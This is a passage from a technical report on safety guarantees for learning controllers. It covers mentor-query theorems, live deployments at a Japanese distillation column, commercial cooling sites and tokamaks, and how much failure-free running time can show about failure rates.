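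Suppose L is 1, the run lasts a year, and the agent asks 100 questions in a world with 3,242 sections. It has no answer for at least 3,142 sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most about 1 in 6,500, and the average risk is 1 in 13,000. But the agent takes about 51,000 wrong actions, so its chance of surviving the year is about 2%.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask in every one. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would matter so little that an agent that was always wrong would still survive with a probability of at least about 61%.

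### When the mentor follows simple enough rules

The mentor in this proof follows no pattern, whereas a real operator follows rules such as "cut the feed above a certain temperature". Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can achieve both goals if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple in one of two senses. They prove this first for two actions and then for any finite number.

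One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "cut the feed above θ degrees" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule cuts the feed at 140 °C but not at 150 °C. In the impossibility proof, the dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if no group of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all states were equally likely.

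The other measure is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by picking the states one by one. If it is finite, the result holds for any sequence of states. The feed rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension because the opponent can always pick a temperature in the gap where the agent does not yet know the answer. Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm that handles such rules.

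Their main algorithm limits both the number of mistakes and the harm from each. To limit the number, it gives every candidate policy a weight, lowers the weights of those that contradict the mentor's answers, and follows a policy drawn at random according to the weights. Occasional random questions keep the weights up to date. To limit the harm, the agent looks for the nearest state in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks the mentor if that state is too far away. The added risk is at most the number of mistakes times the largest harm from one.

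### Carrying an answer over to a similar state

The distance check relies on an assumption called local generalization. If x and x′ are two states and π(x′) is the mentor's action in x′, then

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · distance between x and x′

Suppose the operator opened the coolant valve to 60% at 145 °C. If the agent copies that setting at 146 °C, it adds at most L times one degree to the risk of that step.

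This assumption is needed even when the operator's rule is simple. For example, the operator might do something different only in one narrow temperature range, and any deviation from the operator's choice might be fatal. The class of such rules has a finite VC dimension, but an agent that asks few questions will probably never ask within the narrow range, and it will eventually make a fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that its regret again approaches 1.

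The agent can run the algorithm without knowing L. The owner of the vessel, however, needs L to turn the guarantee into a number.

### Earning reward on a plant with irreversible states

This model compares the agent with the mentor only in states that the agent reaches. If the agent steers the vessel into a state where every action is dangerous, the mentor's chances there are poor too, so the regret stays small. The model also does not account for production.

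Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, remove both limitations. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same starting state. Some states may be irrecoverable, and nobody resets the system. The proof starts from an easy problem, in which the agent guesses the mentor's action at every step, then sees the right answer, and suffers no lasting harm from errors. If the Littlestone dimension is d, a known algorithm makes at most d mistakes, however long it runs. Three reductions lead from there to the hard problem:

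1. The agent sees the answer only at randomly chosen steps, on average k out of T, and learns only from those. This multiplies the bound on its mistakes by at most T/k. An algorithm that makes at most 5 mistakes when it sees every answer makes at most 50 on average when it sees a tenth of them.
2. The agent also asks whenever the nearest state with the same answer is more than a distance ε away. Each remaining mistake then adds a risk of at most Lε. If Lε is 0.00002, 50 mistakes add 0.1%.
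3. An agent that avoids catastrophe in this way also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Its total expected loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk, if the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1.

The last reduction does not change the algorithm. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior cannot depend on them, and the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses payoffs that represent the chance of moving into particular states, so the bound implies that the agent visits states with nearly the same frequency as the mentor would. For the vessel's month, an added risk of 0.1% corresponds to a loss of at most 8.6 steps of full reward, or 43 minutes of production.

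*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proved a regret bound for an agent that asks for help in environments with traps. The proof assumes finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. The 2025 result allows infinitely many states, which suits a vessel that never returns to exactly the same temperature and concentration.

The agent's questions become less frequent only very slowly. With n measured quantities, the total number of questions over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For ten quantities and a year of operation, the agent would ask on 59% of all steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound on the added risk, calculated in the same way, is also 0.59, which is too high to be useful to the vessel's owner. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start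 so that it does not have to cover the whole range of states with questions. For the vessel, ten years of operating logs would be an obvious source, although they contain few answers for the hot states.

### Leaving all exploration to the mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated. As an alternative, they propose Mentee, an agent that never explores on its own. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and mentor policies. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn if the mentor acted for the next step, the next two steps, and so on. The higher these estimates are, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. When it keeps control, it takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs.

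Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing over to its mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. If Mentee kept handing over with more than some fixed probability, it would have to gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. The theorems require the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among the possibilities Mentee considers, and they don't bound how long this takes.

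In a simulation, agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than the mentor and than three agents designed to become optimal everywhere, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in 6.7% of steps.

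Mentee explores as safely as its mentor does, but Cohen and colleagues note that nothing guarantees its other actions are safe. If the operator has always kept the vessel below 145 °C, Mentee may predict from those data that 155 °C would yield more product, and raise the temperature to 155 °C for the expected reward.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case and can ask a human mentor for help. It collects the most probable models of the environment until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that policy, or when every policy could turn out to be worthless.

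For any event that has never happened, such as the wall cracking, there is a model that matches the true environment until the event occurs and gives zero reward from then on. No observation made before the event can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks a person. This reverses the argument that optimal agents try everything, which relied on a model that gives maximal reward after the next attempt.

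The probability that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent gave to the zero-reward model at the start. This covers the agent's whole lifetime, and nobody has to describe the event in advance. But if w is one in a million, a 99.9% guarantee needs a β of 0.999999999. The calculation is also intractable for all but very simple sets of models. And the theorem applies equally to harmless events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first run at 146 °C to the operator. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing among the things the mentor does. If the operator switches at random between two feed rates, the agent learns to use the better one more often.

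### An operator who approves new settings

On a plant, the agent would naturally propose a setting and the operator would approve or reject it. The Japanese company ENEOS included such an approval phase when it introduced a learning controller. The theorems by Plaut and colleagues instead assume that the mentor shows what they would do without help.

Cohen and colleagues explain that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated or unfamiliar for them to think of, and may not recognise the danger when they see it. For example, an agent might propose slightly more feed and slightly more cooling every five minutes for two hours. Each proposal looks harmless, but unreacted material builds up in the cold vessel. It is therefore safer to ask the operator for a setting before showing them the agent's proposal.

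The algorithm that Plaut and colleagues designed for a single measured quantity makes it possible to count the questions. It divides the range into g equal bands, asks once in each band the vessel enters, and reuses the answer there. When the vessel has spent T/g steps in a band, the algorithm splits the band in half and asks again in the half that has no answer. If the range has length 1, there are at most 3g + 2 questions, and

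added risk ≤ 2LKT / g²

where K is the number of intervals within which the mentor always does the same thing.

Suppose the vessel stays between 120 °C and 150 °C, and the operator cuts the feed above some temperature that the agent does not know, so K is 2. Suppose also that an answer from one end of the range, used at the other end, adds at most 1% to the risk of a step, so L is 0.01. To keep the added risk at or below 0.1% for the whole period, the agent needs the following:

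| Period | Bands | Questions, at most | Average per day | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 588 | 1,766 | 59 | 20% |
| One year | 2,051 | 6,155 | 17 | 6% |
| 20 years | 9,171 | 27,515 | 4 | 1.3% |

These are upper limits, and an operator could probably answer 17 questions a day. But the bands for the 30-day run are only 0.05 °C wide, far narrower than the 1 °C sensor error assumed earlier for the vessel, so the agent often could not tell which band it was in. The result also depends heavily on L. If L is really 0.5, the same 588 bands guarantee only that the added risk is at most 5%.

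The task quickly becomes unmanageable as variables are added. An operator who has to approve each combination of 15 temperature bands, 20 feed bands and 20 coolant bands could have up to 6,000 to review. At two minutes each, that would take 200 hours. Adding ten bands of reactant concentration would raise the maximum to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, although the vessel would visit only some of the combinations.

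### Slow answers

In all these models the answer arrives before the agent has to act. Suppose instead that the operator takes 12 minutes to answer. A vessel at 148 °C that is warming by 1 °C a minute reaches 160 °C in that time. Full cooling needs another ten minutes to stop the climb, so the peak could be 170 °C, the damage limit. The agent therefore cannot safely keep its last setting while it waits.

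A backup controller can take over until the operator answers, so that a delay reduces production instead of safety. If the agent asks 59 questions a day and each one reduces output for ten minutes, the vessel would run at reduced output for nearly ten hours a day. The plant would also still need a state in which it can wait safely, which asking the operator seemed to make unnecessary. The agent could ask earlier, while the vessel is still cool, but it would then have to predict which unfamiliar states the plant will reach.

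### Wrong answers

The guarantees are relative to the mentor's own risk. If the operator acting as mentor has a 1% chance of wrecking the vessel in a year, an agent with an added risk of 0.1% has a chance of up to 1.1%.

Occasional slips are harder to account for, because the theorems assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. Even two shifts with different habits violate this assumption. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the agent receives about two wrong answers in the first month. The operator might correct such a mistake five minutes later, but the agent stores the answer and reuses it. In the 30-day example, it can use an answer for about 15 steps before it splits the band, and even then one half of the band keeps the old answer. If the wrong setting carries a 1% risk of damage per step, 15 uses carry a 14% risk.

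A second operator could check each answer. If the two operators' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one question in a million. But two people with the same training may share a misconception, and someone who has approved 500 harmless proposals may look less carefully at the next one.

### Differences the distance does not measure

The agent asks only when a state looks unfamiliar, so the method depends on how it measures similarity. Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as nearly the same. The agent needs a perfectly accurate distance to the nearest familiar state, though it does not have to construct a better measure itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect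 detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem.

On the vessel, the measured state is most likely to omit wear. Suppose that in January the operator approves a feed of 60% at 145 °C. In November the temperature and concentrations are the same, but deposits have slowed the cooling and 60% is no longer safe. The measured distance between the two states is zero, so the agent reuses the January answer without asking. No value of L can make the assumption true here, because the risk differs even though the distance is zero.

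The engineer could add the time since the last cleaning to the measured quantities, but this would require many more questions. Alternatively, answers could expire after a month. The agent would then have to ask up to 1,766 questions every month for as long as the vessel runs, and the share of steps on which it needs help would never go to zero.

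## How learning controllers are kept safe on working plants

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning run a distillation column, and others have cooled commercial buildings and steered plasmas in fusion devices. Nobody proved a probabilistic safety guarantee for any of these installations. Their engineers mostly kept exploration off the plant, gave the controller authority in stages and left the existing protection equipment on.

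### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Conventional automatic control had not coped with changes in the weather and the feed, so operators used to adjust two valves on one column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the column's steam use.

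A reinforcement learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa now does this job. The evidence comes from the companies involved. Yokogawa (2022) announced the first test together with JSR, which owned the plant at the time. The latest account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), was produced with Yokogawa's support and reports a talk by an ENEOS manager at Yokogawa's conference.

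The controller learned in a simulator that engineers had built from design information and plant data. The engineers then ran the trained controller on past records, to see what it would have done when problems occurred, and on live data, to see whether experienced operators agreed with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, they went back to training. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The controller moved the valves itself only after this period.

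The approval phase tested how the real column responds to the agent's settings, which the simulator could not do. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the operators would judge about 17,500 proposals in six months. But the phase did not show how the column would respond to the proposals they rejected, which a controller acting alone would also carry out. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that during the first autonomous run several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the controller, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

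Interlocks remained active throughout. An interlock is a fixed rule, built into the plant's equipment, that blocks or forces an action under stated conditions, whatever the controller commands. On the vessel, an interlock could cut the feed and fully open the coolant at 155 °C. With the same climb rate and cooling delay as before, the temperature would peak at no more than 165 °C, below the damage limit of 170 °C. Unlike a formal shield, which forecasts the result of each proposed action, this interlock only compares a measurement with a threshold set in advance.

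At Yokkaichi, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", according to Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. Rule-based limits also restricted the settings the controller could choose. Operators could switch it off and return to normal control, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned.

The first autonomous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Control Global, no operator had to take over and all of the column's product met specification. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller then handled a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, and ENEOS had attributed no problems to the model.

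The companies' accounts of what happened at the shutdown differ. In the 2023 announcement, they cited the model's continued use after modifications to the plant as a sign of robustness. In the later case study, they reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different shutdowns or modifications. But if engineers replaced the model, the record is evidence that the controller was well maintained, not that it tolerates changes in the plant unaided. In either case, the companies describe learning in a simulator and revisions by engineers, not exploration on the column.

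The record shows that a controller trained in simulation can do useful work for years. It tells us less about a plant like the vessel, because operators had already been running the column by hand and a proven fallback was available from the first day. The companies do not state how often an interlock acted or how often an operator stepped in after the first 35 days. They claim no safety probability, and it is a separate statistical question how much can be inferred from the running time alone.

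### Exploring on live equipment in two buildings

Learning directly on real equipment is rare in the energy sector. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found examples mainly in low-risk settings such as managing energy use in buildings. The best-documented example comes from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building control systems. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe three-month trials at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

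At each site the agent controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. The team had no accurate simulator, so the agent learned from the plant itself. Each night's model included the latest day's data, and the agent used the new model the next time it was in control.

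The model was a group of ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each candidate action, the networks predicted energy use and 24 limited quantities over the next 15 minutes. The agent discarded an action unless, for every upper limit,

average prediction + α · standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

with α set to 1, and it applied the mirror image of this test to lower limits. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7 °C and the networks predict a peak of 6.7 °C on average. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the action passes, because 6.9 is below 7. If the standard deviation is 0.4 °C, the action fails.

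The agent explored only among the actions that passed. In 95% of decisions it chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In the other 5% it subtracted the penalty instead and drew an action at random, favouring those with the lowest scores. Suppose one setting has a predicted power of 500 kW with a spread of 10 kW, and another has 505 kW with a spread of 30 kW. Adding the spread gives scores of 510 and 535, so the agent picks the first setting. When it subtracts the spread, the scores are 490 and 475, and it favours the second setting, about which it has more to learn.

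The agent made 288 decisions on each day it ran the plant, and about 14 of them (5%) were exploratory. It ran the plant on alternate days, so over three months it would have taken roughly 650 exploratory actions at each site. Luo and colleagues removed the actions that looked dangerous before the agent explored. The random exploration that eventually destroys the hypothetical vessel also takes up 5% of decisions, but it draws from all actions, including shutting off the coolant.

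The filter's protection is hard to express as a probability. If the error were normally distributed and the networks' disagreement accurately measured its spread, a margin of one standard deviation would mean that an action that only just passed had about an 84% chance of keeping the plant within an upper limit. Raising that chance to 99.9% would require a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. But the disagreement may understate the error, because ten networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

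### Why the team promised nothing about future readings

The sites had 59 limits on actions, such as a maximum setting for a chiller's water temperature, and 24 limits on sensor readings. The agent could guarantee the action limits by checking each number before sending it. But a sensor reading ten minutes from now also depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the lasting effects of earlier actions, so Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee that the sensor limits would always hold. They designed the agent to respect these limits if its predictions were correct, and adjusted it by hand where necessary.

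They also considered replacing the limits with penalties in the reward. The building managers would then have had to decide how large the penalty should be for each violation, such as water that is one degree too warm for ten minutes, and the team found such figures very hard to obtain.

Some actions had consequences beyond the 15-minute forecast. To avoid wear, a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so an agent that turned one off to save energy might lack cooling an hour later. The team therefore used rules based on expert knowledge and past data, instead of the learned model, to decide when to switch chillers on and off. This in effect limited the agent's learning to decisions where mistakes showed up quickly.

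In one trial, the agent kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's rule-based controller did. In some cases both controllers broke a limit because it was too tight, and the team worked with Trane to correct it. Matching the existing controller is a sensible standard for a building, where small violations were permitted. But the standard is relative, and limits that people revise during a trial cannot serve as a fixed test of safety.

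The building's management system checked each of the agent's actions and could change it before it reached the equipment. If the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or found no action that met all the limits, control returned automatically to the rule-based controller. Staff on either side could also switch the agent off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip a switch before the agent could resume control.

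The agent saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and excluded the two hours after each handover. The baseline was a rule-based controller that engineers had already tuned, so an average building might save more. Luo and colleagues give no safety probability, but the case shows that an agent can explore on live equipment for months when a violation is tolerable and a working controller can take over at any moment.

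### What logged data leave out

Learning from logs seems safer than exploring because the agent takes no new actions on the plant, but the logs may not show what other actions would do. Luo and colleagues started with less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, which had chosen the same settings so consistently that a model could predict energy use from the weather and cooling demand alone. Their first models predicted well but often ignored the actions, and a model that did so was useless for deciding what to change.

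Logs can also be misleading about cause and effect. Suppose the vessel's operators always open the coolant valve further when the vessel gets hot. High coolant flow then coincides with high temperature in the logs, and a model fitted to them could predict that coolant heats the vessel. An agent trained on that model would close the valve when the vessel overheats.

Ordinary measures of accuracy do not reveal such mistakes, so Luo and colleagues built tests from engineering knowledge. One test changed the number of running chillers from two to one in a recorded situation and checked whether the predicted energy use moved in the right direction. It should fall at a cooling load of 200 tons, where one chiller uses less power than two, and rise at 800 tons, where two use less. The average result over many such tests became the main criterion for releasing a new model.

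The team restricted each prediction to the measurements and settings that directly affect it. This helped, but the model still failed to learn how much energy some of the pumps used. The team then trained only on data from the agent's own operation, although the older logs were about ten times as large. The agent's varied actions had been more valuable than the long record of cautious ones. This is discouraging for the vessel, whose owner wants to avoid varied actions near the temperature limit.

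One remedy is to treat whatever the logs do not cover as bad. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe a method called MOReL that learns a model from logs and sends the agent to a fictional "HALT" state, with a penalty, whenever it tries something the model is unsure about. An agent trained this way has no reason to leave familiar conditions. MOReL comes with a bound on the difference between a policy's total reward in the model and on the plant. Part of that bound is

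2γ · r_max · α / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest reward for one step and α now stands for the largest error in the model's transition probabilities over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the highest possible total reward is 100. To keep this part of the bound below 1, α must be below about 0.00005, so no transition probability may be wrong by more than 0.005 percentage points in any situation. Very few logs could support that. The bound also concerns average reward, so even a tight value would not limit the probability of damage.

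### Data centres: deployed systems and plans

The agent in the two buildings was developed from one that Google already used to control cooling in its data centres. Luo and colleagues point out that data centres were easier in one respect, because their demand for cooling is fairly steady. Most later research on data centres has not been tested on real equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) examined 28 control studies, of which 18 relied on simulation alone and five reached physical hardware or a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact numbers may be off, but the imbalance is large.

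Much of the recent work uses a digital twin, a simulation of a particular facility that engineers keep up to date with live measurements. One example is DCVerse, a platform from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba. Several agents train in the twin, and each proposes an action for the current situation. The twin simulates the proposals, replaces any that would break a limit with the nearest safe action, and selects the best. Before the action goes to the equipment, an expert may approve it, change it or fall back on a cautious policy. This review is optional in the published algorithm.

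The reported energy savings of up to 4.09% come from simulation in a digital twin of a data centre, although the abstract describes case studies on the real data centre's cooling system. The finding that the air entering the servers always stayed between 18 and 27 °C and between 30% and 60% relative humidity also comes from the twin. The twin reproduced measured power and temperatures with average errors of between 0.5% and 2.9%, which is accurate enough to estimate energy use. The temperature and humidity finding is weak evidence of safety, because the agents were tested in the same twin they were trained in, and an agent that has learned to exploit an error in the twin will still pass the test. Testing the agents on a separately built model, or on the real equipment with limited control authority, could expose this.

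Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs a more complete theory and trials in large, real data centres. They do not derive a probability that the limits hold. For now, DCVerse is best seen as a detailed plan for deployment, with results only from the simulated half.

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated test environment for the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The simulation covers the system from the cooling towers down to the valves that supply groups of servers, so researchers can compare learning algorithms without using the real machine. Naug and colleagues do not claim to have deployed a controller. They also convert trained policies into decision trees, which engineers can read and check line by line. That could help an operator spot a dangerous rule before deployment, though a readable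 rule may still be wrong if the simulation is inaccurate.

Shadow operation is a step between testing on a twin and live control. The new controller receives live measurements and computes its actions while the old controller runs the plant. The live-data checks at Yokkaichi worked this way. Shadow operation adds almost no risk, and it can uncover software faults, misread sensors and absurd proposals. But it cannot show what the proposals would have done. If the shadow controller proposes a feed of 60% and the operator chooses 50%, the vessel's response gives no direct evidence about 60%. The old controller's actions also determine which states occur, so the comparison never covers conditions that it avoids.

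### Why a fusion plasma cannot simply be switched off

Stopping is usually the safe choice for a cooling plant with time to spare, but not for a tokamak. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines a very hot plasma with magnetic fields. A large electric current in the plasma produces part of these fields. If the plasma becomes unstable, confinement can collapse suddenly. This collapse, called a disruption, can damage the machine, and the danger grows with the current and the stored energy. Operators therefore end a run by gradually reducing both, a process called a ramp-down.

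The ramp-down is itself risky. A common guide to how dense a plasma can become before it is likely to disrupt is the Greenwald fraction,

f = n · π · a² / I

where n is the density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a the plasma's radius in metres and I its current in millions of amperes. The limit is roughly f = 1. If the fraction is 0.6 and the operator halves the current before the density has time to fall, it becomes 1.2. Lowering the current too fast can thus cause the very disruption that the ramp-down is meant to prevent. Shrinking the plasma quickly lowers f but brings it closer to other instabilities.

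*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites results from the Joint European Torus, a large tokamak in Britain, as a warning. In one type of high-performance run, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of runs with a disruption from about 20% to about 50%. The chance of ten runs without a disruption is 11% at the lower rate and 0.1% at the higher one. Most disruptions in that campaign happened while operators were ending the plasma.

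Each run of a tokamak, called a discharge or shot, begins with a new plasma, so it is partly an episode with a reset. After a failed shot, the operators can try the same starting conditions again, and between shots they have time to study the data and change the controller. But a new shot does not repair a damaged wall or restore the wall's earlier surface condition, which affects how the next plasma behaves. A small research device can survive many disruptions, but a single disruption on a large machine could require a long repair, so a learning agent there cannot count on another shot.

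### Learning between shots at TCV

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to plan ramp-downs in advance for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. They first trained a model of the plasma on 311 earlier shots, only five of which were in the high-performance range they wanted to control. The model combined known physics, such as the balance of energy flowing in and out, with neural networks for the parts that physics describes poorly. It could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second.

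An agent trained in this model to choose how fast to change the current, the heating and the plasma's shape, within limits the researchers set on the Greenwald fraction and three other warning signs of instability. The researchers then programmed the resulting schedule into the control system by hand. No part of the system learned or explored during a shot. The researchers planned in advance because they consider this easier to apply to future machines, where safety is critical, than a learned controller that acts in real time.

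With the previous schedule, two shots had disrupted at about 80,000 amperes, after starting at 140,000. The goal was to get below 40,000. The experiment consisted of nine shots:

| Shots | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First schedule from the agent | Reached the goal, then disrupted; an old software fault had distorted the plasma's shape |
| 2–3 | Work on the software fault | Used for debugging |
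| 4 | Fault repaired | Disrupted when the plasma moved vertically out of control |
| 5 | Training now included errors in the plasma's position | Ended at low current and energy |
| 6–7 | New training on the latest data | Ended below the goal |
| 8–9 | Starting current 20% higher, with no earlier ramp-down data | Ended below the goal |

The fourth shot ended in a disruption. Its schedule was acceptable if the plasma kept exactly the planned distance from the wall, but a small deviation made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. Nobody had thought to include this uncertainty in the simulation. The researchers then added random deviations of this kind, and the agent found a schedule that was slightly less stable under perfect control but far less sensitive to errors. A later shot had similar deviations without the surge in instability. This approach relied on TCV being able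 to withstand the disruption that exposed the problem.

The last two shots tested conditions modestly beyond the data. In one, a heating beam failed and an instability appeared that the model did not include, but the plasma still ended safely. The researchers found a statistically significant reduction in the energy left at the end, but advise caution because there were few shots and a tokamak changes from day to day. The model's predictions for earlier shots also had large errors in the worst 5% of cases. The agent planned for a high probability of success in its simulation, but no theorem guarantees that probability on the real machine.

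### Controlling a plasma 4,000 times a second

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) let a trained neural network control the magnetic coils on DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak in San Diego. The network read the magnetic sensors and set 18 coils every 250 microseconds, making 12,000 decisions in three seconds. No person can approve each action at that speed, and a safety check has to finish within a fraction of a millisecond.

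Each controller learned entirely in a simulator, over about 500,000 interactions. To prepare the network for differences between the simulator and the real machine, the researchers varied the starting temperatures, coil currents and sensor noise.

The researchers limited the possible consequences of a failure. The network took over only at the end of a discharge, after other scientists had finished their measurements. The first test lasted half a second, with a separate, conventional controller still stabilising the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second. The next lasted three seconds, and the researchers switched off the conventional controller partway through. The network continued without any visible loss of control quality.

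That longer test also went outside the training range, with stronger heating than in the reference case. The network held the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Improved controllers did better, and the best one kept the average deviation from the desired shape below 1.2 centimetres in most of 11 shots. One point on the plasma's boundary was typically about 4 centimetres off vertically.

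These error figures cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each test, a window the researchers selected to exclude the transitions after a change. That is reasonable for judging precision, but a safety guarantee would also have to cover the transitions, because a plasma can briefly touch the wall and then return to position. Subbotin and colleagues do not claim a probability of safety. For future power plants, they propose defining normal operation as the range of conditions used in training and leaving everything outside it to the machine's protection system.

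### Tolerating a wrong model but not a wrong sensor

A controller for a new machine has to start with little or no data from that machine. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, tested how well a trained policy performs when the plasma behaves differently from the training model. They tested it only in simulation, on a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France.

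Every half second, the policy adjusted the current, the heating power and the height of the plasma. It had to bring the stored energy and the safety factor to their targets. The safety factor measures how the magnetic field lines twist, and a value that is too low makes the plasma unstable. On the model used for training, the policy brought both quantities within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 cases. The researchers then changed the physics of heat transport, the density and the share of heating power that the plasma absorbs. Without further training, the typical error was still about 5%.

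In most of the 15 misses, the policy kept the energy close to its target but let the safety factor drift, because the reward weighted a percentage error in energy more heavily than the same error in the safety factor. In the cases the researchers describe, the safety factor ended too high, which is less dangerous than too low. But the reward treated errors in both directions alike, so it did not train the policy to err on the safer side.

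Feedback lets the policy tolerate a wrong model. If the heating has less effect than expected, the measured energy stays low and the policy increases the heating. But feedback fails when the measurement is wrong. Choi and colleagues set a target of 270 megajoules and made the energy sensor read 50 megajoules too low. The policy raised the heating until the sensor read about 268 megajoules. The true energy was then 318 megajoules, 18% above the target, but the policy's data looked normal.

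If the vessel's temperature sensor read 10 °C too low, a controller with a target of 145 °C would hold the vessel at 155 °C. An interlock that used the same sensor and tripped at a reading of 155 °C would act only at a true temperature of 165 °C. The vessel could then climb to 175 °C, past the damage limit, before full cooling stopped it. An interlock with its own correct sensor would trip as soon as the vessel reached 155 °C.

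## What failure-free running time can prove

The main evidence that the learning controller at Yokkaichi is safe is that it has run without trouble. Such a record supports only a fairly weak upper bound on the failure rate.

### From hours to a failure rate

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for n hours without one is

e^(−λn)

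A controller with a high failure rate is unlikely to get through a long run. To find the bound, an engineer looks for the rate at which a failure-free run would have only a 5% chance, so that e^(−λn) = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, which gives

λ = 3 / n

If a controller runs for time n without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/n. The 95% refers to this test, which a controller with a higher failure rate would pass at most one time in twenty.

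The first autonomous run at Yokkaichi lasted 35 days, or 840 hours, so the bound is about 0.0036 failures per hour. That run therefore cannot rule out a failure every 12 days. Four years of routine use contain at most about 35,000 running hours, which gives a bound of about 0.00009 per hour, or one failure in 16 months. At that rate, the vessel would have a 6% chance of failure each month. To show the 99.9% chance of a failure-free month that its owner wants, the vessel would have to run for 246 years without a failure. A single failure during that time would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.7.

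The failure-free record also describes the whole installation, including its interlocks and operators, so the bound for the controller alone may be much weaker.

### What the safety standard asks for

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, which concerns electronic systems that must work correctly for equipment to be safe. It has four safety integrity levels, based on the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously and on the probability of failing when needed for functions that rarely have to act, such as interlocks. "Rarely" means no more than once a year, among other conditions, according to Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High*. The ranges below come from the 2010 edition, as reproduced by the testing company Intertek (2026). The other columns show how much failure-free experience would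 establish the upper end of each range with 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years without failure | Probability of failing on demand | Successful demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
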